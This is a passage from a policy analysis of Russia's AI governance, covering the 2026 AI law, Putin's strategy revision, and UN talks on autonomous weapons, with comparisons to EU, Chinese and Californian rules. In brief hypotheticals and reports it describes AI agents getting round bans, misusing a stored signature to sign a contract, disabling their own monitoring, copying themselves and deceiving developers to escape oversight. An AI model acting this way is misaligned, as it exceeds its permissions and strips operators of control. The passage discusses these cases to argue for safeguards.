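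This arrangement lets the government amend technical requirements without a new law, which is useful because AI models change faster than parliament usually works. But it also lets ministers weaken requirements with less public debate, and the same government wants companies to adopt AI quickly.

Press accounts differ on when the law takes effect. Татар-информ gives 1 September 2026 for the main provisions and 1 March 2027 for those on the government's requirements and developers' duties. The Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) also gives September for the main provisions. RT and Парламентская газета give March 2027 for the main part, probably referring to the provisions that matter most to developers. In early December 2026, the definitions were therefore in force, but the provisions on developers' duties were not.

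### Dangerous capabilities, incidents and shutdown

The clearest safety-related duty is about security and applies to developers of sovereign and national models. Digital Policy Alert's *Federation Council adopted Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) classifies it as cybersecurity regulation. It should help keep intruders away from a model and its data.

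Татар-информ, Гончарук and Парламентская газета don't mention any duty to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as writing malicious software or helping to design a pathogen. They also don't mention a duty to report incidents or to make sure that people can shut a model down. At least one of them would probably have mentioned duties this burdensome, so the law most likely contains none of them.

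Some signs point to a broader principle. On the day of the Duma vote, Парламентская газета published an article headlined "Artificial intelligence will not be allowed to take decisions for a person". Мельникова also mentions ethical norms among the law's contents. Such a norm could guide the government when it writes the detailed rules, but it would add little to the ethics code without a required test or a power to interrupt the system.

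An older law fills part of the gap on incident reporting. Federal Law No. 187-FZ of 2017 requires operators of critical information infrastructure to report computer incidents, which it defines to include breakdowns that no attacker caused. If a model crashed a substation's control system, the grid company would have to report it. But the law would not require a developer to report that a model had disabled its own monitoring during a laboratory test, because no infrastructure would have failed. The laboratory incident might be the more useful warning, because other developers could act on it before anyone connected a similar model to the grid.

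Some testing may come through standards. A developer has tried out the Institute for System Programming's draft standard for secure AI development. Padaryan and colleagues report that it calls for continuous monitoring of AI in use, protection of the training process, and tests in which specialists imitate an attacker. They hoped it would be adopted in 2026, which they acknowledged was optimistic. Most of the tests planned for the institute's testing platform concern attacks on a model or its data, but one planned for the third quarter of 2026 would use examples unlike the training data, which would help to find ordinary failures.

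Officials have gone further on driverless taxis. The interior ministry and the FSB proposed a right to stop these vehicles by force, according to a November 2026 headline in Парламентская газета. Police can see the taxi they need to stop, but stopping a model running in several data centres would require controls that its developer had built in beforehand.

### The presidential commission on AI

The commission began with Putin's call for a "headquarters" to lead the AI industry, which he told the government and his own administration to set up on 19 November 2025. According to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), he noted that an analytical centre already existed under the digital ministry but lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry.

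Putin's main argument was sovereignty. He called domestic generative models vital to it, saying that large language models could influence the views of entire nations (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, Reuters).

Putin created the commission in February 2026 to coordinate AI policy and analyse the risks. Grigorenko is a co-chair, and the members include the defence minister, the FSB director and Sberbank's Gref, so the commission brings together people who regulate AI, sell it and use it for security. After a Kremlin meeting on 10 April, *Putin announced the establishment of a committee* (2026) described the commission as still to be created, although it already existed. It adds that the commission is also to develop the national AI strategy.

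At the April meeting, Putin asked for domestic products that were as sovereign as possible, with foundation models developed and trained entirely without foreign algorithm libraries. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the meeting also linked AI to national defence. The July law was less demanding, since it created the national category for models with open foreign components. The drafters evidently saw that Russian companies still needed these components.

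Agencies were also to replace paper reports with public demonstrations of their algorithms. This makes it harder for a ministry to claim credit for software that doesn't exist. But a demonstration usually shows a system doing what its makers prepared it to do. To learn how the system fails, the commission would need people outside the agency to choose the tasks.

The commission could become an effective safety body because its members have the authority to obtain information and stop a state project. But the same people are responsible for spreading AI through the economy and the armed forces, and each serious risk they confirmed would slow that work.

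### A strategy to 2030 or to 2036

Putin proposed the new edition on 26 November 2026 at the AI Journey conference in Moscow. He wanted to update the national strategy "designed to run until 2036" and approve a national action plan, according to *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ* (Бадич, 2026). Several news reports took this to mean that Russia already had an AI strategy to 2036.

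The strategy Putin approved by Decree No. 490 has 2030 in its title, and the targets added in 2024 are also for 2030. At an earlier AI Journey conference, Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko also described the strategy as running until 2030, according to HSE. The 2036 date therefore most likely belongs to the proposed edition. It also matches the longer horizon of the national development goals Putin set in May 2024.

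The timing fits the strategy's schedule. Under paragraph 59, the president is supposed to amend it every three years, so the next changes are due around February 2027. Two days before the speech, the government had already prepared a draft national plan for introducing AI. Badich describes the plan's main purpose as getting AI into use across the economy with concrete practical results.

Putin wanted people and autonomous systems to work together as harmoniously as possible, and he wanted management, production, the economy and social services to change accordingly. This goes beyond the 2019 strategy, which treated AI mostly as a technology Russia had to develop and sell.

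栾 (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a report for China's news agency Xinhua, lists what Putin asked for to support domestic models:

- digitising large amounts of reliable data for training;
- a screen on mobile devices where users can choose an AI model or agent, including Russian ones;
- conditions that help domestic models spread faster, so that investment in them pays off;
- wider use of AI in research and in national technology projects.

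He also proposed partnerships between the state and private investors to build data centres quickly and connect them to the power grid. These measures would strengthen Russian developers, and the choice screen might give users more freedom if it listed the models fairly. The measures don't cover how developers should test the more capable models the new data centres would make possible.

### The "cunning" networks in Putin's speech

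*ИИ вышел на качественно иной уровень автономности, заявил Путин* (РИА Новости, 2026) reports that Putin said AI had reached a qualitatively new level of autonomy. He wanted rules to set the limits of AI agents' powers, that is, "the steps that they cannot take without human control and participation". *Путин заявил о необходимости разграничений задач для ИИ и человека* (Балакирев, 2026) adds that Putin said neural networks were becoming smarter and more cunning, and were even trying to get round certain bans.

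This danger comes closest to loss of control of any in the speech. The 2019 strategy has nothing as direct, since its only warning about strong AI concerns the consequences of social and technological change. But Putin's proposed remedy, a list of forbidden steps, does not fully answer his own warning, because it will not be enough to stop networks if they evade bans.

Suppose a factory lets an agent negotiate with suppliers but requires a manager to sign every contract. If the manager's electronic signature is stored on a server the agent can reach, the agent might use it to finish an urgent order. A legal limit could help the factory cancel the contract afterwards, but to prevent the misuse, the factory would have to keep the signature on a device only the manager can use. Regulators could require that kind of separation and test whether agents can get past it.

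The passage may have had the narrower purpose of regulating transactions made by AI agents. Putin also called for mechanisms for making and carrying out transactions with the help of AI, and businesses need to know when an agent's signature binds them. Rules written only for this purpose would cover contracts and payments, but might leave out an agent that copies itself to another server or changes its own monitoring software.

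Most of the other dangers in the speech came from people's actions. Life.ru's *Путин предупредил о способности ИИ усиливать ошибки и злой умысел людей* (2026) reports a warning that AI with unrestricted access to information systems can multiply the effects of human mistakes and malicious acts. Герцен (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ*, mentions the "shadow" use of AI at work, for example when an accountant pastes the payroll into a chatbot without telling anyone. Limiting what a system can access would help with these dangers and reduce the damage an uncontrolled agent could do.

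Putin also returned to foreign control, warning in Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026) against a situation where outsiders "press a button, and everything stops working". He considered it just as dangerous if they secretly used a program for their own ends. He added that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of people without their noticing. The off switch he describes is a threat because a foreign supplier holds it. An operator who has lost control of a system also needs such a switch, so the new rules would have to keep it while preventing foreign suppliers from controlling it.

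According to RT's *Путин: Россия должна сама контролировать безопасность отечественных ИИ-моделей* (2026), Putin wanted Russia itself to control the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models. "Behaviour" is a useful addition, since the law's two categories depend mainly on a model's origin. The government could address behaviour in the requirements it may set from March 2027, for example by making developers show that operators can interrupt a model mid-task. But Life.ru reports that Putin also told the conference that Russia should support AI and not try to stop technological progress with bans, so officials drafting such a requirement will have to show that it is not excessive.

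## Russia's positions abroad on autonomous weapons and AI governance

The AI ethics code excludes military AI, and the 2019 strategy set no limits on how the army may use it. Russia's clearest public statements on human control over military AI are in papers its diplomats wrote for the United Nations. Most were for talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

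### What Russia counts as human control

Russia's 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. This definition is very narrow. If a soldier sends a drone to patrol ten kilometres of road and the drone chooses which vehicles to attack, Russia could say that the soldier was involved because he launched the drone and picked the road. A drone that destroys itself on impact may also be excluded as ordnance. Russia had already argued in a 2018 paper that existing highly automated systems should not count as autonomous weapons.

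Russia accepts that people should control autonomous weapons. It wants each weapon's control system to let a human operator or an "upper-level control system" intervene, including by switching the weapon off. This is more explicit than anything in the civilian code, which has no general provision for switching a system off. But an upper-level control system could be another computer, so the wording does not guarantee that a person can stop the weapon.

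The submission lists eight means of control:

- greater reliability and fault tolerance;
- limits on the types of targets;
- limits on how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates;
- timely intervention and deactivation;
- tests in real operating conditions;
- trained operators;
- control over production;
- control over disposal.

Of these methods of human control, only the fourth, an off switch, lets anyone stop a weapon that is already attacking the wrong target. Limits on time and area are also useful because they work even when nobody can communicate with the weapon. A drone that shuts down after 20 minutes can do only limited damage if the enemy jams its radio link. Reliability, training and factory supervision make mistakes rarer, but they don't let anyone control a weapon in flight. Russia leaves the choice among these methods to each state, so a government could claim to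 have human control without providing an off switch.

Many other governments want a standard of "meaningful human control", which would require people to have real influence over the use of force. Russia rejects the term, arguing that it is unrelated to law and likely to politicise the talks. *No New Rules Needed*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, summarises Russia's position as holding that humans must remain accountable for lethal force and that each state decides how to ensure this.

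### The case against new law

Russia argues that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already covers autonomous weapons. This law forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks and requires precautions to protect civilians. In Russia's view, the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible for the result. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Russia opposes a common procedure for these reviews and points out that states need not publish the results. In an earlier paper, Russia called the existing rules sufficient and saw no need to adapt them to autonomy.

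These rules apply, but they can be hard to enforce when a machine chooses the target. For example, a commander might order a swarm of drones to destroy artillery in a valley, and the software might mistake a farm's irrigation pipes for gun barrels. The commander may have had no reason to expect the error. The legal review may have missed it too, and outsiders cannot check because the review is secret. A ban on weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict would deal with the problem before the attack.

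In its 2024 submission, Russia also makes a humanitarian case for autonomous weapons, arguing that they can aim more accurately than people and so reduce the risk to civilians. It expects them to reduce the harm that comes from an operator's errors, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Tired and frightened soldiers do make terrible mistakes, but a soldier's conscience can also stop an unlawful attack, and a machine that always follows its programming removes that protection. In his revision of the national strategy the same year, Putin told lawmakers not to leave moral choice to AI, including any decision that can affect a person's life, but Russia's diplomats don't apply this principle to weapons.

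In its June 2026 paper on military AI, Russia calls AI technologies neutral and objects to bringing ethics and human rights law into the talks. It also considers it inappropriate to discuss "reliability, explainability and traceability" as ways to prevent malfunctions, arguing that these categories are subjective and not legal. Yet the same paper lists greater reliability among the means of human control, and explainability is a principle of Russia's own AI strategy. Russia may accept both as engineering aims and object only to other states judging it by them.

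### Votes at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each resolution before the full Assembly confirms it. The resolutions do not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against |
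| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Against |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Against |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Probably against |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Probably against |

In 2023 Belarus, India, Mali and Niger joined Russia in voting against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in committee, according to the United Nations. The full General Assembly then adopted it with 152 votes in favour. In 2024 only Belarus and North Korea voted with Russia, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). China abstained in committee in both years.

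The 2025 text called for work on the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Russia had even more reason to oppose this text than the earlier ones. The UN library's catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists Russia as an additional sponsor, but that contradicts everything Russia has written on the subject and is probably an error. In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest resolution in the First Committee.

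Russia gives two main reasons for its opposition. It wants the expert group under the weapons convention to keep handling the subject, because it expects the group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The Russian Foreign Ministry also objects that the Assembly's drafts concentrate on "challenges", "concerns" and "negative consequences" and neglect the weapons' advantages. The first reason has some merit, since a treaty that the main military powers refuse to join would leave many of the most advanced weapons unregulated. But Russia also has a veto in the expert group, which it lacks in the Assembly.

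Russia has also opposed wider resolutions on military AI. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted one by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations reports that Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva, and Russia still wrote its June 2026 paper for them.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that both countries also opposed a resolution on AI and nuclear weapons in committee. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Russia therefore declined to support an international demand for human control where a failure could kill millions of people, though its vote does not mean that it would let a machine launch a missile.

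### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Russia has long argued that states must agree on a definition of autonomous weapons before they can discuss limits. In June 2026 it repeated that talks on restrictions or prohibitions would be premature without one. On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). By then, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

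The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, draws partly on delegates' accounts to describe the final night. He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

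ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed the United States as well as Russia. Russia may have thought the September definition had too little substance to build on, although Løvold writes that Russia and the United States had themselves weakened the report. If the lack of a definition had been the main obstacle, Russia should have been more willing to negotiate in November than in June, but there is no sign that it was.

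### The alliance's recommendations on AI law

The parliamentary assembly of the Russian-led Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO) adopted a more cautious text on 9 December 2024, a set of non-binding recommendations on AI and robotics for national security. The recommendations cover Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Tajikistan. The assembly resolved to send them to the member parliaments to use in improving their laws.

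The Parliamentary Assembly proposes ten principles. One balances development and security according to risk, putting security first for high-risk technologies and development first for low-risk ones. Another is technological sovereignty. Under the principle of human control, the law should guarantee that a person can intervene in an AI system's work and stop it. This requirement goes further than the Russian ethics code and resembles the rule in the European Union's AI Act, which the same document summarises.

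The recommendations do not address an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Apart from the power to stop a system, the closest provision is the principle of continuity, which calls for constant monitoring because AI systems can turn out to have "unplanned, undocumented properties" once they are in use. A loss of control might begin with such properties. But the monitoring covers incidents in information security, so, like the security principle in Russia's 2024 revision, it could miss an agent that ignores stop commands even though no intruder has tampered with it.

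Some of the assembly's practical proposals are stricter than Russian law. It wants compulsory licences for creating and operating military, dual-use and special-purpose AI. Developers of high-risk systems would have to inform a state authority, and member states would exchange information about emerging threats. Licensing would at least let officials ask, before a system is used, how people can stop it. The recommendations don't specify the conditions for a licence.

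Duma speaker Vyacheslav Volodin signed the resolution as the assembly's chairman, but the AI law the Duma passed 19 months later apparently has no such rule on stopping a system.

### Declarations Russia joined and did not join

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It warns that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and mentions problems of control. Russia did not attend the summit. The British government chose the guests, so the missing signature is not evidence that Russia rejected the warning.

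The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit on responsible military AI (REAIM) in 2023, and Russia has since rejected the whole format. In its June 2026 paper, Russia calls such summits "destructive" because, it argues, a small circle of states agrees on standards there and then tries to impose them on everyone else.

Russia has been more willing to accept texts that give the UN the leading role in governing civilian AI. In July 2025 it joined the BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance, which emphasises development, fair access and digital sovereignty. It also let the General Assembly adopt two resolutions without a vote, though this is weak evidence of support because it shows only that no state insisted on one. The first resolution, in March 2024, concerned safe and trustworthy civilian AI for sustainable development. The second, in August 2025, set up a scientific panel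 and a global dialogue on AI.

The council of the CSTO's parliamentary assembly issued its own statement in June 2024, calling for civilian AI to be "regulated, controlled, safe, reliable" and for international rules under the UN (CSTO, 2024). It warned of influence on mass consciousness, social conflict and interference with critical infrastructure, but did not mention that an uncontrolled system could cause such interference.

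### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

Russia's most general objection to international standards is that they help the countries already ahead in AI. In the June 2026 paper, Russia asks who would decide whether a state uses military AI responsibly, and by what criteria. It argues that the leading countries would write rules that preserve their own freedom to act but hold back development in "undesirable" countries. The CSTO statement similarly opposes artificial restrictions on access to AI and the infrastructure it needs.

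This can happen even when the same rule applies to every country. Suppose a new standard required ten million simulated missions before an army could use a targeting system. A country with large data centres might finish in a week, while one cut off from advanced processors might need a year. Countries with the most advanced technology could also wait to propose the standard until their own systems had passed.

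Supporters of a treaty reply that states share some dangers that none can remove alone. Two countries' autonomous weapons could react to each other along a border and start a battle before any officer understood what was happening, and restraint on one side might not prevent it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Geneva conference to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Two scholars in Moscow, Zagaynov and Zagaynov (2025), also report the view that a loss of human control over life-and-death decisions requires international agreements.

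Russia's argument is stronger against summits that exclude it than against a treaty under the weapons convention, where nobody could impose a rule on it. The Associated Press also counts Russia among the leading developers of AI weapons, so it would not simply be a latecomer held back by others. Some limits would also give rich countries very little advantage, because a maximum time that a weapon may operate alone, or a compulsory off switch, needs no large data centre. Both are already on Russia's own list of ways to keep control.

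## How the texts rank development, sovereignty and catastrophic risk

The wording of a principle is a poor guide to priorities, because a government can praise safety in every document and still do nothing about it. A stricter test of how the texts rank a subject has five parts: whether they make it an aim, give it an indicator that officials have to report, fund it, give someone a duty to act on it, and name an enforcer to check that this is done.

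The table applies these questions to development, technological sovereignty, ordinary product safety and loss of control. A question mark means the entry is doubtful.

| Document | Development | Sovereignty | Product safety | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, 2019 | aim, indicator, money, duty, enforcer | aim, indicator, money, duty, enforcer | aim, indicator?, money?, duty | none |
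| Regulation concept, 2020 | aim | aim | aim | aim? |
| Ethics code, 2021 | aim, duty?, enforcer? | aim? | aim, duty?, enforcer? | aim, duty?, enforcer? |
| Revision of the strategy, 2024 | aim, indicator, money, duty, enforcer | aim, indicator?, money, duty, enforcer | aim, money?, duty, enforcer? | none |
| AI law, 2026 | aim, money? | aim, money?, duty?, enforcer? | aim, duty?, enforcer? | none |

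### The doubtful entries

None of the ten main indicators in the 2024 revision measures sovereignty in the sense of independence from foreign suppliers. The one-exaflop target counts computing power in Russia, so the country could reach it entirely with foreign processors. The 2019 text was stricter because it required Russian processors to match foreign ones.

The 2019 strategy measures product safety only through an indicator shared with AI promotion, which tracks progress towards a legal system that both guarantees public safety and stimulates AI. Officials could measure that progress by counting new laws. Funding for safety is doubtful, because the clearly identifiable sums came to less than 1% of the federal project. The 2024 revision provides for a council on the safe use of AI, but its powers are unclear, so it is uncertain whether the council could enforce safety.

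The code imposes only moral duties, and the commission can do little more than propose removing a signatory from the register. For the code, loss of control has the same three entries as product safety. This overstates how firmly the code addresses loss of control, since clause 2.9 only recommends preventing the threats from strong AI. The 2020 concept's aim is listed as doubtful because the concept calls for human control of AI only as far as the system's planned autonomy allows.

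The entries for the 2026 law depend largely on rules that the government has yet to write. According to Interfax, the government may decide when only sovereign or national models are permitted, for example in state information systems. The law also allows for state support, but press accounts give no amount.

The strategy's principle of security covers "negative consequences" of any kind, which is too broad to show how the strategy ranks one danger against another. A generous reader might still take that breadth as a reason to replace "none" with "aim?" in the last column.

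The table also leaves out the rest of Russian law, which gives more weight to ordinary product safety, most clearly for medical AI. Neznamov and colleagues explain that software can count as a medical product, which its maker must register with the federal health-care watchdog. The watchdog has up to 50 working days to decide, not counting clinical tests, and there are 12 national standards for AI in clinical medicine. A program that reads mammograms therefore faces binding checks regardless of the AI strategy. A 2023 law also requires owners of websites that recommend films or news to disclose that they use recommendation algorithms, and bars them from using the algorithms to violate people's rights.

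The strategy says little about product safety partly because other laws cover it. That excuse does not apply to loss of control, because none of the laws that Neznamov and colleagues review deals with it.

### The case that development and sovereignty come first

The argument has four premises:

1. The official aims favour growth and independence.
2. Officials measure and pay for growth, and neglect what they do not measure.
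3. Where safety would slow growth, the drafters chose growth.
4. The drafters knew about loss of control and left it out anyway.

The strategy's aims favour growth, although less so since 2024. None of the six tasks in the CSET translation of the 2019 strategy mentions safety. Safety appears mostly as an expected benefit of AI, which would predict accidents at work, take people out of dangerous jobs and reduce the threat of pandemics. The revised strategy has eight tasks, according to the mednet.ru summary. Six concern infrastructure, support for developers, research, skills, wider adoption and international cooperation. The other two are the compulsory use of trusted AI where a failure could damage Russia's security, and a system of regulation that also makes the use of AI safe. Product safety has a higher priority than in 2019, but loss of control still has no task of its own.

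HSE reports that Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko announced a survey of how widely organisations and executive bodies had introduced AI, and that the answers would feed into the strategy's indicators. A ministry that has to report its adoption of AI, but not accidents involving AI, will probably prioritise adoption.

Spending is a less reliable sign of priorities. In *Научные проблемы обеспечения технологического суверенитета в области технологий искусственного интеллекта*, the computer scientist Vladimir Betelin (2024) cites a draft report for the industry ministry on what federal bodies had spent on AI since 2019. The total was 19.1 billion roubles, of which 59% went on equipment and software, 29% on research and 12% on developing AI products. Betelin found no data in the report on what the research and development had achieved. If the spending figures are such a poor measure of progress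 in AI, they can't be a good measure of how seriously officials took safety. The civilian budget also leaves out defence work, and in 2020 Nocetti found that the defence sector still monopolised both basic research and applications.

The third premise, that the drafters chose growth over safety, needs the most qualification, though there is good evidence for it. The 2019 strategy warns against excessive regulation, and the government dropped the liability rules from its AI bill. Neznamov and colleagues also report that the revised strategy makes the introduction of AI a condition for receiving subsidies. A dairy that wants state money for a new plant might therefore have to automate its quality control. Neznamov and colleagues mention no matching condition that the dairy be able to switch the system off.

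But the strategy did not force lawmakers to be lenient. www1.ru reports that the April 2025 draft, which would ban AI systems of unacceptable risk, was written to implement the same strategy. Sovereignty also sometimes takes priority over faster adoption. If a hospital that runs critical infrastructure may use only Russian models, it may have to wait for a good one, as will patients who could have benefited from a foreign model. Compulsory certification of AI in critical infrastructure also slows adoption. These texts limit growth for the sake of national security and sovereignty, but not to address the control problem.

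The AI ethics code had mentioned recursive self-improvement, in clause 2.9, by 2021. The AI Alliance, which drew up the code, also has a formal role in amending the strategy. The 2024 revision repeats the code's rule on moral choice, which is a page away from clause 2.9, almost word for word, so its drafters evidently had the code in front of them. The mednet.ru summary lists no principle or task that resembles clause 2.9, though a summary can omit things.

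This shows that the idea was available, but not that anyone considered and rejected it. Officials who thought strong AI was decades away had an innocent reason to leave it for later. That reason had largely gone by November 2026, when Putin told a Moscow conference that neural networks were trying to get round bans. The proposed new edition of the strategy will therefore be a much better test of this premise than the earlier editions.

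### The case against

A defender of the Russian approach can point to the ethics code, which covered self-improving AI a year before ChatGPT appeared, when many policymakers still thought of AI as software for recognising faces. The code also identifies systems that should not be built. Under clause 1.2, in the English edition from AI Alliance Russia, developers should predict at the earliest stage whether a system might damage people's cognitive abilities, and refrain from developing one that does so on purpose. A tutoring app designed to make pupils dependent on it would be an example.

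Clause 1.2 supports the critics' case as much as the defenders', because it shows that the drafters could write a rule of restraint when they wanted one. They could have added that developers should refrain from building a system they do not know how to stop, but they recommended cooperation instead.

A better argument relies on the general duty to prevent harm. Nobody can list every way a new technology will fail, but a broad duty covers even dangers no drafter has thought of. A court or ministry that applied the strategy's security principle seriously would have to consider loss of control, even without an amendment.

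General duties can work well, as they do in much of negligence law, because judges, insurers and inspectors turn them into specific expectations over the years. Russian officials have begun to do this for faulty AI products, through technical standards, medical registration and the commission on harm in experimental regimes. Nobody has begun to do it for loss of control, and court cases would fill that gap only after accidents had happened.

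The most persuasive defence of this ranking is that Russia is behind in AI. The Moscow Times, in an opinion piece written after Putin's AI speech of November 2023, put the Kremlin's 2024 allocation for AI research at 5.2 billion roubles (about $57 million). The United States government had allocated fifty times as much in 2022, and American venture capital firms had invested seven times more than the US government. Given this gap, a Russian official could argue that the first system to escape human control will almost certainly come from an American or Chinese laboratory, and that Russian rules cannot prevent that. The official could add that dependence on foreign models is a danger Russian policy can reduce now.

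This is a reasonable argument for spending most of the budget on catching up, but it does not justify having no rules on control. A company can lose control of a dangerous model it did not train. It can download an open model, give the model access to its payment system and servers, and then be unable to revoke that access quickly enough. Rules on how companies connect and supervise agents would help even if every model came from abroad.

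The strategy also says that Russia has considerable potential to become an international leader in AI, citing its school Olympiad winners and its place among the top ten countries for publications in physics, mathematics and chemistry. It orders research on strong AI as well. A government that plans to lead in building such systems cannot excuse a lack of safeguards by saying that others will build the systems first.

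### Europe, China and California

Other governments have written rules or guidance that deal with loss of control by name. Three examples show how differently they go about it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its preamble mentions unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers must test their models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply with the Act's binding duties. Every developer who signs it must assess four risks,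 including loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include self-improvement and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance from a national standards committee. The first edition, published in September 2024, warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The September 2025 edition made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework recommends safeguards to developers and users but has no penalties of its own. China's stricter rules cover the content models produce. According to The Moscow Times, Chinese developers have to check random samples of their training data and reject a source if more than 5% of the samples contain forbidden material.

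California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue over $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades its oversight. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

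California's rule on internal use covers the case that clause 2.9 of the Russian code may miss, a model that improves itself in the laboratory before anyone outside has used it. But SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do. Neither SB 53 nor the Russian code sets a level of risk at which companies have to stop.

Russian developers would probably stay below the European and Californian thresholds for some time. If Russia reached its 2030 target of one exaflop and used every AI supercomputer in the country at full speed to train a single model, it would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁵ calculations and more than three years to reach 10²⁶. This supports the defence that Russia is behind. Copying either threshold into Russian law would therefore accomplish very little. A rule suited to Russia would have to depend on what a system can do and what it has access to, whoever trained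 it.

### Whether Russia is unusual

Governments commonly put development first. Nocetti describes Russia as one of many great and medium-sized powers affected by "AI nationalism", which led them to write national strategies. He also likens Russia to the European Union, since both want the benefits of open trade in technology while protecting their own market. Neznamov and colleagues find that governments are generally wary of one universal AI law and prefer flexible rules.

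Growth strategies focus on growth in every country, so it would also be unfair to compare Russia's only with other governments' safety rules. But the European Union, China and California also have separate documents in which a public authority tells developers about loss of control. In Russia, the closest equivalent is a code drawn up by a business association. The CSTO assembly's call for a guaranteed power to stop AI systems has apparently had no effect on Russian law.

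Early polls suggest that the Russian public has not pressed for such a document either. Nocetti cites one in which 54% of respondents viewed AI and robots favourably and another in which only 29% thought they understood what AI is. He found more anxiety in France and Britain. These figures predate ChatGPT, so they explain the gap in the 2019 strategy better than the gap in the 2026 law.

### How scholars and officials read the approach

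Neznamov, Chache and Churilova see the Russian approach as a balance between supporting innovation and protecting the public. They call it "hybrid" because it combines laws, ethical rules and technical standards. They note that the revised strategy has 28 areas of regulation, compared with nine in the original. At a government session in September 2023, officials had set regulatory goals for 2030, which were to adapt the best foreign practices, remove excessive administrative barriers and gain large-scale influence over international rules. They wanted to create a "comfortable jurisdiction" for developing safe AI.

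The word "safe" and the number of areas both matter, but three Sberbank lawyers describe the revision's regulatory aims as largely about giving developers access to data. For large generative models, they say the task is to remove unjustified restrictions and settle where developers' responsibility ends. Their jobs mean they know the rules better than most outsiders but have little reason to find them too weak.

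According to surveys, the share of AI developers who regarded regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. This could mean that the state has found rules that protect people without hindering developers, or that the rules require so little that few developers notice them. To tell which, one would have to ask developers what they had changed because of a rule.

Betelin, an academician of the Russian Academy of Sciences, is much less content and connects safety with sovereignty more closely than the strategy does. He argues that the foreign neural networks on which Russian AI relies have no mathematical proof of stability, so a small change in the input can produce a completely different answer. He therefore considers their use in defence or health care a threat that neither regulations nor ethical norms can avert. He wants Russia to replace them with domestic networks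 that have such proofs, and to use AI only where it is cheaper or faster than existing methods.

Betelin's main example is an assistant that suggests diagnoses in Moscow's clinics. In tests it was 87% accurate on the 95 most common diagnoses. He calculates that with 15 million visits a year, a 13% error rate would mean almost two million wrong diagnoses, nearly 30 times the 70,000 medical errors that the health ministry counts annually. The comparison is too harsh, because a doctor can overrule a wrong suggestion and the official figure surely leaves out many of the mistakes doctors make. But he is right that tests can reveal errors without proving that none are left.

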